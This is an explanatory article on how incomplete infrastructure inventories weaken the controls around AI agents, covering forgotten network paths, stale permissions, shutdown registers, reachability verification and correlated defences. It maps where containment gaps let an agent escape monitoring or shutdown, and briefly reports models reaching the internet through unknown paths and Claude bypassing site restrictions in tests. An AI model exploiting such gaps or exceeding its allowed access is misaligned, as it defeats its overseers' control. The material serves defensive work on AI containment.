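# Inaccurate infrastructure inventories and the reliability of AI control setups

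## Infrastructure inventories and what AI controls take from them

An infrastructure inventory is an organisation's record of its machines, services, accounts, permissions and network connections. Organisations that run AI agents rely on it to decide where to put blocks and which accounts to restrict. Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy up its internal databases without ever reaching the internet. The network team finds two exits to the internet on the network diagram and installs a blocking rule at each. The diagram omits a third exit, which an engineer set up two years ago so that a supplier could service a machine remotely. Both rules work, and a test at either exit would confirm that, but the agent can still reach the internet through the third exit while the people in charge of it believe it can't.

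An AI agent, in this sense, is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or call cloud services. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents that pursue loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. Some can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

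The two blocking rules are part of the company's control setup, the limits, monitors and approvals meant to prevent the agent from doing serious harm even if it errs or misbehaves. A control setup often includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the agent. It may also use default deny, a rule that blocks every connection or action that nobody has expressly allowed. Default deny would not have protected the company here, because the rule works only where someone has installed it, and the company could not install it at an exit it didn't know about.

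The network diagram is one piece of the inventory. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an asset inventory as "an organized, regularly updated list of an organization's systems, hardware, and software". It lists fourteen details to collect first for each item, including its network address, open ports and services, user accounts and logging. The US government's catalogue of security controls also calls for recording software owners, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*.

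*Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, shows most clearly how an inventory entry becomes a control. It advises operators to record what each asset needs to communicate with, over which protocols and ports, and then to configure their firewall filters from that record, so a mistake in the record becomes a mistake in the firewall. Both guides address operational technology, the computers that run power stations and waterworks, but a team that builds a firewall around an AI agent works the same way.

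Drift is the growing difference between the recorded or intended infrastructure and what is running. Reconciliation means comparing the record with the running system and correcting one of them. Which one to correct depends on what is needed. If the company still needs the supplier's connection, it should fix the diagram and add a third rule; if the supplier left last year, it should remove the connection. An inventory can also be wrong from its first day, without any drift, because whoever drew it misunderstood what a contractor had built.

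### The forms an inventory takes

Few organisations have a single inventory. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) sets out the groundwork for "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. That groundwork begins with separate inventories of users, devices and applications, a catalogue of data, and a map of how data flows between systems. Different teams tend to keep these lists in different formats, each with its own gaps.

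The simplest inventory is a spreadsheet in which someone lists the servers and their owners, and which they update when they remember to. This can work well for a small organisation, and a person who knows why a machine exists can write down the reason, which automated tools rarely do. But the file contains only what its keeper knew, and outdated rows look the same as current ones.

Larger organisations often keep a configuration management database, which records machines, software and the dependencies between them. It draws on change requests filed by staff and on tools that scan the network for devices. If nobody files a request for a change, the database omits it until a scan finds it, and scanners cover only the parts of the network that someone has set them to search. The supplier's connection could easily be in a part that nobody scans, for the same reason that it isn't on the diagram.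 Operators sometimes have good reason to leave equipment out of scans. The NCSC warns that active scanning can freeze or crash older industrial devices.

A cloud provider has to know what it is running, so its resource list is usually more accurate than one a customer types by hand. But Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that each kind of resource has its own interface and that the cloud offers no central view. Tools that try to assemble one have to repeatedly query every resource type in every region. The list also covers only the customer's known accounts, so it leaves out the account that a team opened on a company credit card, as well as the whole office network. It includes databases but seldom records why they exist.

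Infrastructure as code means describing cloud resources in text files, which a tool uses to create and change those resources. The files are an unusually good record of what a team intended, because colleagues can review them and see who changed what, but the cloud may not match them. Yang and colleagues describe three versions of a team's infrastructure under Terraform, the most common such tool: the files that engineers write, a state file listing the resources that Terraform manages, and the live cloud. The files and the state file can agree while the cloud differs, because Terraform does not discover resources that someone created another way. If an engineer has altered a resource that Terraform does manage, the next run can reverse the change, even if it was an emergency block on an agent's access.

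An identity directory lists accounts, groups and what each may do. Many of the accounts are service accounts, also called non-human identities, which are for software rather than people. A person or program gets access to an account with a credential, such as a password, key or token. The directory does not show where credentials have been copied, for example into an old script, and it omits accounts that exist only on one machine or inside an outside web service.

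The directory can also fail to show who is acting. If two agents and a nightly backup job share one service account, the directory has one row for all three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity and keys, and keeping a registry that staff periodically check against the agents actually running. This practice is still taking shape. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute, NIST, was asking how an enterprise might identify its agents and what information about them is essential.

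### Three kinds of omission

An omission is something that exists but is missing from the inventory. For the control of agents, three kinds matter most.

A **forgotten network path** is a working connection that nobody responsible for the controls knows about. The supplier's connection is one example. Another is an old broadband line that a branch office kept when the company moved everyone to a central connection. The bill is still paid by direct debit, and the router is still on.

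A **stale permission** is an access right that still works after the need for it has ended. For example, a bookkeeper moves to the sales team and a year later can still open the payroll folder. This kind fits the word "omission" less neatly than the others, because the directory may well list the right. But the directory doesn't show that the need has ended, so a reviewer reading the list sees nothing odd.

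An **undocumented service** is a running program or machine that appears in no inventory. For example, a developer might copy the booking website to a spare machine to test a new layout, then leave the copy running with customer data in it. An AI agent can also be an undocumented service. *Incomplete Asset Inventory*, an entry in the security vendor Pillar Security's list of AI risks, gives the example of an agent on a developer's computer that has authority to merge code and that the security team doesn't know about.

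### How omissions arise

Most drift begins with engineers doing ordinary work. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers bypass their own infrastructure-as-code files. During an outage, engineers apply fixes directly because editing the files and deploying them takes longer. They also test performance settings by hand, since writing and deploying code for every trial is tedious, and they switch on extra logging or temporary dashboards while hunting for a bug. Yang and colleagues consider these changes valid, but drift results when nobody copies them back into the files. The interviews don't show how often each reason occurs.

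Staff turnover degrades an inventory more slowly. If an organisation has no process for recording changes, the NCSC suggests asking its experts, who probably still know what changed, but this stops working once they leave. Departures also leave permissions and service accounts without an owner. These are hard to clean up even after someone notices them, because people are reluctant to remove them without knowing what would break.

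Mergers produce many omissions at once. Two companies join their networks with a link meant for the transition, and each brings its own directory and naming scheme. Each company's inventory covers only its old network, so the link may appear in neither, although it is the connection both security teams most need to know about.

Inventories can also miss trials that nobody shut down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises a survey that the industry body ran with the company Token Security. In the survey, 82% of organisations had found at least one AI agent or automated workflow in the past year that security or IT staff did not know about. That category is broad, and some of these finds were presumably small scripts, but the summary's explanation seems right. Such agents often start without going through an approval process,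 as a plug-in, a feature switched on in an existing web service, or a quick internal script that gains access to several systems. The summary observes that an agent that nobody formally adopted is unlikely to be formally retired.

Agents add to the problem by creating resources themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work along chains of delegation that operators cannot always see. An agent testing a software change might create a temporary server and a key to reach it, report success and leave both in place. Human engineers sometimes do this too, but an agent can do it many times an hour, and it has no reason to record what it creates unless its instructions or tools require an inventory entry. The inventory the company uses to contain the agent therefore becomes less accurate as the agent works.

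### Which control relies on which record

Official guidance and the AI laboratories' public statements recommend broadly the same controls for agents: isolating them, giving them as few permissions as possible, monitoring them, having a person approve dangerous steps, and keeping a way to stop them. Each control depends on a different part of the inventory.

| Control | Record it relies on | What fails if the record is wrong |
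|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Diagram or list of connections, with protocols and ports | The filters stand at the listed exits, and traffic through an unlisted exit meets no filter |
| Permission limits | Identity directory, with the reason for each right | The agent keeps rights that its task does not need, or picks them up through a shared account |
| Activity monitoring | List of the machines, tools and accounts that should send logs | Actions on an unlisted machine leave reviewers nothing to read, and the silence looks like good behaviour |
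| Human approval | List of sensitive systems and high-impact actions | No request reaches the approver, or the approver decides from a wrong description of the target |
| Shutdown | Register of running agents, sub-agents, scheduled jobs and credentials | Operators stop everything on the register, and whatever is not on it keeps running |

Permission limits can go out of date within a single session. Some systems check an agent's rights once, at start-up, and then rely on that result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about such stale "allow" decisions and recommend a fresh check at every request. They also warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list, which specifies what an agent may use, may give the agent access to unintended resources or commands. A fresh check helps only if the directory entry it consults is current. If the entry still grants last year's access,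 the system will approve the request.

Monitoring is often weakest at the tools an agent acts through. According to the same guide, these tools may operate outside the monitored boundary. An operator may then have a full log of the agent's requests but no log of what the tools did in response.

Human approval also depends on the inventory, even though a person can notice things a rule cannot. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval. The agencies assign that decision to the system's designers or operators, and advise them to sort actions by likely impact and by how hard they are to reverse. They can only do this for systems they know about. The approver also relies on the inventory. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database whose entry reads "test copy, safe to remove", but a live service began using that database in June. A careful approver would check the entry and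 approve the deletion.

In separate advice published in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents among the controls an organisation may need. Such a mechanism ends only the processes it is connected to. Nobody will think to stop a sub-agent on another machine, or a job that the agent scheduled for the night, unless it has its own entry on the register. A credential that the agent created also keeps working until someone revokes it.

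### Failures that are not inventory errors

Agents also get past their limits for reasons unrelated to an inaccurate inventory, and those failures need different repairs. A workable way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether a complete and current inventory would have led the team to set the control differently. At the company with three exits, it would have led the team to install a third rule.

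An unknown software flaw fails that test because better records would not have closed the gap. Even if the diagram shows every exit and the database lists every firewall with its version number, a firewall can have a defect that nobody has discovered. Better records would, however, help the team find every affected firewall once the defect was known. The two failures can also combine, as when the maker has released a fix but one firewall misses it because it is on no list. In that case, the organisation could have prevented only the omission.

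Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its models reached the internet through an open path from test environments that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew were connected, whereas OpenAI's models had earlier left an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. By September, Anthropic had counted four open-path incidents, as reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and OpenAI has reported a similar misconfiguration in tests of its own models. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet access path before the tests began as one measure that would have helped. Such validation can correct a wrong record, but it would have done little against an unknown flaw.

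Access granted on purpose is a separate problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical update agent with broad write access to the files on company devices, which deletes the firewall logs because a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to. This could happen even if the inventory were completely accurate, because the organisation knew about the access and chose to grant it. The fix is to grant less access. An incident reported in October 2026 is probably another example. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Anthropic responded by withdrawing access, which suggests it had known the access was there.

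This distinction blurs over time. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. At that point, the organisation has chosen to grant the access, perhaps unwisely. If the agent later stops handling contracts and nobody reviews the permissions again, the same access becomes a stale permission, even though the directory has not changed.

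## How a missing entry defeats a control: the argument and the arithmetic

Much of a control setup rests on claims that no route leads from the agent to some target, such as the internet, the payroll database or the account that can switch off logging. A security team can check such a claim by drawing its infrastructure as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, where each point is a system or an account. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can also act on B, because the network lets A connect to B and A holds any credential that B requires. A route is a chain of arrows followed in the direction they point.

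Adding an arrow can create routes but never removes one, since every existing chain remains. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026), a paper on how AI agents' access grows over time, calls this property monotonicity. Suppose the real infrastructure contains every arrow in the record and a few more. Any route the team finds in the record also exists in reality, but if the team finds none, a route may still exist through the unrecorded arrows. Containment depends on showing that no route exists, so the team can reason flawlessly from the record and still not prove that the real infrastructure is contained.

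An undocumented service can be a stepping stone for the agent if one arrow leads into it and another leads out. It can also be the destination, like the forgotten copy of the booking website, where nobody has checked whether the agent can reach the customer data.

### A route with one missing link

Suppose a company wants to keep an agent away from its payroll database. According to the inventory, the agent may query a reports server, and a backup server copies the payroll database every night. The inventory lists no connection between the two servers, so the team concludes that the agent has no route to payroll.

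Last spring, however, an engineer moved some old reports from the reports server to the backup server. The move required a connection between the two servers and a password saved on the reports server, and the engineer left both in place. The real infrastructure now has a route from the agent to payroll, through the reports server and then the backup server.

Every entry in this inventory is correct. The payroll database accepts connections from the backup server, and the agent has access to the reports server, both as intended. One reviewer could examine the agent's permissions and another the database, and neither would find anything wrong. The inventory omits a connection between two systems that neither reviewer has a reason to examine.

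One link can also expose much more than one database. Suppose 12 systems can reach the reports server and the backup server can reach 8, with each count including the server itself. The link then creates up to 12 × 8 = 96 pairs in which one system can newly reach another. A forgotten link in the middle of a network is therefore usually worse than one at its edge.

### Entries for things that no longer exist

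An inventory can also list connections that no longer exist. The recorded graph then has more arrows than the real one, so a finding of "no route" still holds. The extra entries usually lead to wasted effort, such as adding a blocking rule at an exit that has closed. A team that is unsure whether a connection still exists is better off leaving it in the inventory.

This reasoning fails for entries that describe a restriction. Suppose the inventory lists a monitor on the reports server, but somebody switched it off during an outage. Reviewers will then count on alerts that it no longer sends. Campbell therefore distinguishes potential reach, which can only grow as components are added, from effective reach, which is what remains after deny rules, quotas and other guardrails. A record that still lists a lost guardrail understates the agent's effective reach.

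Surplus entries also do harm when safety depends on a route existing. Operators need a working path from the stop button to every agent, and from every machine to the log store. If the inventory lists a connection that has gone dead, they may conclude that a path works when it doesn't. An unrecorded connection can't cause that mistake. Outdated allow lists can also give an agent access that nobody approved. If a list still permits traffic to a retired server's address, and the network has since given that address to a new machine, the agent may be able to reach the new machine.

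### What formal network analysis proves

Software can check routes on networks far too large to draw. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, a tool that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), built for its customers' networks and its own. Tiros combines a formal specification of how each kind of network component behaves (such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules) with a snapshot listing one network's machines, subnets and routing tables.

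Tiros turns the specification, the snapshot and a question into a logical formula, then passes the formula to an automated solver. One version treats a packet's addresses and ports as unknowns. Each arrow in the graph is open only to packets that meet certain conditions. For example, the arrow from a machine to its subnet is closed to any packet with the wrong source address. The solver searches for values of the unknowns that open every arrow on some path from start to finish. If no such values exist, no packet can make the journey in that model. Ordinary testing cannot establish this, because a tester can send only some of the possible packets.

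The method is fast enough for routine use. On 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018, the quicker solver typically needed about 1.4 seconds. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates has used Tiros to prove, before deploying new network designs, that they leave no path by which data could escape. A team trying to contain an AI agent wants to prove a very similar claim.

Batfish, a tool that many large companies use, reads the configuration files of routers, firewalls and cloud networks, calculates how the devices would forward traffic, and verifies properties such as "no packet from A reaches B". *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can load a network of 2,735 devices and answer 100 reachability questions in five minutes. The paper also describes an engineer who expected to alter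 two devices to change how a network connected to its provider. Repeated checks with Batfish showed that ten needed altering. Tools like this are very good at preventing mistakes in reasoning about a correct record.

They do much less about an incorrect record. Tiros sends no packets, so if the snapshot lacks a connection, the proof ignores it. A snapshot of a cloud provider's own settings will usually omit less than a hand-drawn diagram, but it still has limits. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) documents a service that searches a customer's network for unwanted paths, and it lists many paths that the service does not report:

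- paths that include resources in another account or region
- paths that go out through the internet and come back into a second network
- traffic that uses IPv6, the newer internet address system
- paths over Direct Connect, AWS's private lines to customers' premises
- paths through a customer's own machines, if those machines change how packets travel.

A clean result for one account therefore does not rule out an open path through another. Some of the gaps cause false alarms rather than missed paths. For instance, the service does not evaluate the rules of AWS's network firewalls, so it may report a path that a firewall blocks.

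*Debugging network reachability with blocked paths* says that a companion service, Reachability Analyzer, uses the Tiros model to answer questions about one source and one destination. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that this service, too, covers only IPv4 and requires both ends to be in the same region. A question on AWS's user forum, *Why ping works but reachability analyzer does not for strongswan*, gives a small example of the tool having an incomplete record of a working network. The customer's test message got through, but the analyser could not analyse the connection. The reply explained that the analyser reads the network's configuration, which contained nothing about how the customer had set up strongSwan, a program for encrypted connections.

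The specification can be wrong as well as the snapshot. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's modelling errors came from router behaviour that manufacturers had not documented, such as how a router handles a reference to an undefined routing policy. They now compare Batfish with emulated routers, which has greatly reduced such errors, but they do not guarantee that the model matches reality.

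Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, had AI coding agents do this repair work. The agents added three missing features to a verifier and corrected it whenever it disagreed with a simulator or with emulated routers. At first they followed the published standard for choosing between routes, but the comparisons showed that the router software used a different order. All six reported runs with the two stronger models ended in full agreement on the test cases, and each cost about $19 to $42. The method should make specifications cheaper to maintain, and Protogeros and colleagues say most networks are still not verified. However, it does little to help with a missing entry, because an emulator runs the configuration files it receives, so a router without a file is absent from both sides of the comparison.

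Regular snapshots help with some drift. Brown and colleagues report that changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks, and that engineers use Batfish on periodic snapshots to catch the errors these changes introduce. This works for devices whose settings the team already collects. Batfish can also compare two versions of a network and show which locations are reachable in only one, as *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes. A team that discovers a forgotten connection could add it to the model and see which locations it had made reachable.

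### Access that nobody approved as a whole

An organisation can approve every arrow and still never have approved the route. Campbell works through a hypothetical agent whose job is to summarise one dataset. Over time, reviewers approve three changes:

1. The agent may create temporary internal stores for that dataset, each with an expiry date.
2. It may read a second, sensitive dataset to improve its summaries.
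3. It may pass work to a child agent, which inherits its rights to read data and create stores.

Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent copy the sensitive dataset into a store, keep the store past its expiry date as a searchable index, and give the child agent a lasting credential to query it. No reviewer considered that outcome, because each looked only at the right being requested. In Campbell's terms, two sets of components together can reach everything that each can reach alone, and sometimes more.

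Campbell adds a contrasting case to show that accumulated changes are not always a problem. The same agent gets a second summarising tool, a looser rate limit and a formatting tool, but the combined reach of these three changes stays within policy.

The harmful case assumes that the storage system doesn't enforce the conditions of the approvals. Reviewers approved stores only for the first dataset and for a limited time. If the system refused other data and deleted each store on schedule, the third approval would open up very little access. Campbell's model accounts for this by counting a failure as realised only if the guardrails in force don't block the access. The danger therefore lies largely in conditions that appear in an approval but that the system doesn't enforce. Such a condition is another surplus entry of the harmful kind, because it records a barrier that does not exist.

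The underlying idea is old, as Campbell acknowledges. Organisations have long separated duties so that no employee holds two rights that are dangerous together, and tools such as BloodHound search graphs of accounts and permissions for unexpected routes. Campbell adds the step of recalculating the agent's combined reach after every approved change. Reconciliation alone would come too late, because the record and the running system can still match at the third approval. An omission appears only when the agent builds the index, which no inventory lists. Campbell offers no experiment, so it remains unknown how often real approvals combine in this way.

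Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten approved changes have 1,013 combinations of two or more. A graph search doesn't need to list them. It starts at the agent and follows every arrow once, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. This is a quick way to check the combinations, provided the graph includes permissions as well as network connections and no arrows are missing.

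### Estimating how many assets are missing

Comparing two incomplete searches gives an estimate of how many assets remain unfound. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If four-fifths of the second group carry marks, the first catch probably included about four-fifths of the population.

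Suppose scan A finds 400 of a company's assets, scan B finds 350, and 280 appear in both. Scan A found 280 of scan B's 350, or 80%. If it also found 80% of everything, the total N is:

N = 400 × 350 / 280 = 500

Between them, the scans found 400 + 350 − 280 = 470 different assets, so about 30 are in neither.

Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to the whole internet. By sending messages and waiting for answers, they found 524 million addresses in use. Six further sources, including the logs of a gaming platform and of Wikipedia edits, raised the count to 714 million. They estimated the true total at 950 to 1,090 million or more, which means that roughly a quarter to a third of the addresses in use were in none of the seven sources.

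The simple formula depends on several assumptions, and each can push the answer in a particular direction.

**The estimate assumes that the scans are independent.** If assets that scan A finds are also easier for scan B to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the company has 600 assets, and scan A found two-thirds of them but 80% of those that scan B found, perhaps because both scans cover the same well-managed offices. Then 130 assets would be unseen, not 30. If the scans tend to find different assets, the estimate is too high.

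The method assumes that every asset has an equal chance of discovery and that none has a zero chance. Zander and colleagues note that private servers were invisible to all of their sources, so the method does not count them. If a company keeps fragile industrial equipment out of both scans, the estimate will exclude that equipment.

The estimate assumes that the population stays the same between scans, but temporary cloud machines may exist for only one of them. This reduces the overlap between the scans and pushes the estimate above the number of assets that exist at any one time.

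The estimate assumes that staff match the two lists correctly. If ten machines appear under different names in the two scans, the apparent overlap falls to 270 and the estimate rises to about 519.

For an inventory, dependence and invisible assets are probably the bigger problems, because two scans by the same company tend to search the same places. It is safer to treat 30 as a low estimate. A third source, such as supplier invoices, may reveal assets that no scan can detect. It also makes it possible to estimate how strongly the other two sources depend on each other, which is how Zander and colleagues use their extra sources.

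### From missing assets to an open route

Most missing assets will not help an agent reach anything important. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 30 has a 2% chance of providing a forbidden route. If those chances are independent, the probability that none does is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 55%. The probability of at least one route is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

To bring this below 5%, the company could leave at most two assets unseen. If the scans overlapped too much and 130 assets are missing, the figure rises to 93%.

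Independence is doubtful here too. If all 30 machines sit in one forgotten office, whether they provide routes depends on whether that office has a link to the agent's network. In the extreme case, the machines provide 30 routes or none, and the chance of at least one falls to 2%. If the routes never occur together, the chance rises to 60%, the highest possible with these figures. The expected number of routes is 0.6 in every case. Clustering therefore makes it less likely that any route exists but increases the number of routes when one does, so a company that finds one route from a forgotten office should expect more.

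The calculation also leaves out routes that need two missing assets. Thirty assets form 435 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of completing a route, and all the chances were independent, the overall figure would rise from 45% to about 65%.

### How often to reconcile

Infrastructure keeps changing after a scan, so a team also has to decide how often to repeat it. Suppose that unrecorded changes arrive at a steady rate of c per day and that the team reconciles its inventory every T days, finding and recording all of them. The backlog climbs from zero to c × T just before each check, so its average is:

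average backlog = c × T / 2

The table applies this to two unrecorded changes a day, assuming each adds an asset with the same independent 2% chance of providing a route.

| Reconciliation | Average backlog | Chance of a route at that backlog | Backlog just before a check | Chance of a route at that backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 30 | 45% | 60 | 70% |
| Every 7 days | 7 | 13% | 14 | 25% |
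| Every day | 1 | 2% | 2 | 4% |

Halving either the reconciliation interval or the rate of unrecorded changes halves the average backlog. Reducing the rate matters more once agents create resources themselves. An agent that leaves one unrecorded resource behind every hour adds 24 a day, so even daily reconciliation leaves an average backlog of 12.

Real checks also miss some changes. If each monthly check finds a random 80% of the outstanding changes, the average backlog settles at 45 instead of 30. More frequent checks can make up for this, because the next check will probably find a change that the last one missed. But if one change in ten happens somewhere the reconciliation tool doesn't cover, the company accumulates 73 permanent omissions in a year, however often it runs the tool.

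Existing entries also go out of date. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate the average share of a copied database that is current, assuming that its entries change at random. This share is (1 − e⁻ʳ)/r, where r is the average number of changes to an entry between two checks. For entries that change about once a month, it is 63% with monthly checks, 89% with weekly checks and 98% with daily checks.

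If staff check entries at haphazard times, such as only when somebody looks one up, the share of entries that are current falls from 63% to 50% for the same number of checks. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their model on web pages, which may change more evenly than company networks do. A merger or a migration can make hundreds of entries wrong in one night, and a check the next morning is then far more useful than an average check.

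### Whether layered defences make an omission harmless

Organisations put several defences around an agent so that no single mistake defeats the whole setup, so a sceptic could still doubt that one missing entry matters. If a network filter misses 5% of forbidden actions and a separate monitor also misses 5%, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% would escape both, provided the failures are independent.

The objection is right when the layers are independent. Suppose each of the 30 missing assets still has a 2% chance of providing a route, but the system at the far end also requires a credential, and this second barrier fails independently 5% of the time. The chance of at least one usable route then drops from 45% to about 3%.

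Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain why it is hard to make two layers of defence fail independently. Their example is two intrusion detection systems, but the same mathematics applies to a filter and a monitor. The probability that both miss a random event is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to miss the same events. Even if the two layers run on separate machines and come from separate suppliers, the covariance will be large if the same events are hard for both to detect.

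A shared inventory creates this situation. Suppose that 95% of forbidden actions would use routes in the inventory and 5% would use unlisted ones, and that the team sets up both the filter and the monitor from that inventory. Both layers work perfectly on listed routes and fail on unlisted ones. Each layer misses 5% of forbidden actions, as before, but now they miss the same 5%, so the second layer adds nothing and the combined miss rate is 5%. The product of the two miss rates is still 0.25%, and the covariance accounts for the other 4.75 percentage points.

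Most real cases will fall between these extremes, but even a modest shared cause makes it much more likely that both layers miss the same action. If only a fifth of each layer's misses come from the inventory and the rest are independent, about 1.2% of forbidden actions get past both layers, more than four times the rate if all misses were independent.

Adding layers can still help. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict, but systems that combined several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. If either of two layers can stop an action on its own, the two together miss no more often than the better layer alone. But it is a mistake to multiply their miss rates without checking what the layers have in common.

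Littlewood and Strigini prefer to choose each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get past the others. By that reasoning, a filter that depends on the inventory should be paired with a layer that doesn't. A monitor could watch the traffic leaving the agent's machine, or the team could apply default deny on that machine, which requires no list of the exits beyond it. Littlewood and Strigini also advise measuring detection separately for each type of attack, because an average hides weaknesses that the layers share. A team could do the same by reporting results for listed and unlisted routes separately, which would require setting up some test connections without telling the people who configure the controls.

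## Measurements of live cloud accounts

The calculations above used invented figures for how many stale permissions and forgotten connections an organisation has. Most of the real figures come from security vendors, which sell software that monitors customers' cloud accounts for problems. The software collects telemetry, an automatic stream of data about settings and activity, and the vendors regularly publish statistics from it. They also sell fixes for the problems they count, so they have a reason to make the results sound alarming. But they have data from inside thousands of organisations, which few outside researchers can get.

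Telemetry can show that a key is four years old or that nobody has used an account since the spring. It doesn't include the customer's inventory, so a vendor can't tell whether the old key is registered with an owner and a reason or whether everyone has forgotten it. The vendors' percentages therefore measure conditions that often accompany inventory errors, not the rate of errors themselves. Measuring that rate requires comparing the records with the running systems, as some auditors do.

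### Old keys

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of organisations that use AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, all of them customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. Most of the data date from September 2026. The report tracks the age of access keys, credentials that usually keep working until someone deletes them. Among AWS users with at least one working key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications registered in Microsoft's Entra identity directory, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

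A key's age matters because anyone who holds the key can use it, including an AI agent that finds it in an old script. People have probably copied an older key to more places, and its creator is more likely to have left. But an old key can also be intended and recorded. For example, a factory machine might upload its readings with a key from 2021 because its software supports nothing newer, and the register might say so. A key that someone created last week and told nobody about is a worse inventory error, even though it counts as young.

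The share of users with old keys can also rise while their number stays the same, because Datadog leaves out users who have no keys. Suppose a company has 100 users with keys, 20 of whom have old ones, and moves 33 of the users with newer keys to temporary credentials. The share with old keys rises from 20% to 30% (20 of 67), although the company is safer than before. This may explain part of the increase at AWS. Datadog's customers have been moving away from long-lived credentials in at least one respect, as the share whose staff sign in to the AWS console only through a central login rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. Still, the old keys in this example remain as dangerous as before, and a migration may well leave behind the keys whose purpose nobody was sure of.

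Datadog also examined organisations that deploy software to the cloud through GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and deployment jobs automatically. These jobs can use long-lived keys, or they can prove their identity each time and receive a credential that soon expires. At AWS, 54% of the organisations used only expiring credentials, 24% used only long-lived keys, and 22% used both. At Azure, 52% used both. Datadog took these figures from activity logs, so they include only keys in use. They exclude stale permissions such as keys that a team stopped using after switching to expiring credentials but never deleted.

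When a customer sets up a resource in Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for building with AI models, Azure creates long-lived keys for it by default, and 97% of organisations keep that setting. A team that lists only the credentials its engineers have created will miss these keys.

### Management accounts and data perimeters

AWS customers can group their accounts under a management account, which administers all the others. Datadog advises keeping ordinary programs out of it, because an intruder who gained control of one could then control the whole organisation. In 2026, 14% of the organisations still ran virtual servers there, up from 9% in 2025. The central restrictions that AWS offers for the other accounts do not apply in the management account, so they would not restrict an agent on one of those servers. The inventory may well list the servers, but the people who set up the agent's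 controls could miss them if they work from a design document in which the management account is empty.

A data perimeter is a set of rules that allows access to cloud data only if a request has a valid credential and sufficient permissions and comes from a trusted account or network. Without one, a leaked key can work from anywhere. A perimeter can therefore make up for some inventory errors, since it rejects an old key used from outside even if nobody knows the key exists. It helps less against a company's own agent, which usually runs inside the trusted network, so requests it makes with an old key it finds there will pass the location check.

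The share of AWS customers with some form of data perimeter rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. Datadog's breakdown shows where these customers put their data perimeter rules. The percentages cover organisations with at least one bucket (a container for stored files), private gateway or central policy of the kinds listed.

| Type of rule | What one rule covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | One storage bucket | 33% | 47% |
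| Endpoint policy | One private gateway from a network to an AWS service | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policy | Users and roles across many accounts | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policy | Resources across many accounts | 0.1% | 0.4% |

For an organisation with a poor inventory, the difference between the first row and the last matters more than the total. A bucket policy protects only the bucket it is attached to, so a forgotten bucket probably has none. A resource control policy covers every bucket in the accounts beneath it, including any missing from the inventory, but almost no organisation uses one as a data perimeter.

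The 55% also includes organisations that have barely begun, because Datadog counted any policy with at least one condition that refers to a trusted account or network. A single rule on a single bucket was enough for an organisation to qualify. The 2026 count also includes three conditions that AWS introduced in August 2025, which may account for some of the growth.

### Excessive permissions and neglected machines

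Tenable, another security vendor, analysed anonymised telemetry from its scans of customers' clouds. Tenable (2026) says it collected most of the data between April and October 2025 and continued until December for some of the findings on AI. Its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 65% of organisations had "forgotten" cloud credentials, down from 84% in the 2024 edition. The term covers both unused keys and unrotated keys, meaning those that nobody has replaced on schedule, so a key that the payroll program uses every night would count as forgotten if it was overdue for replacement.

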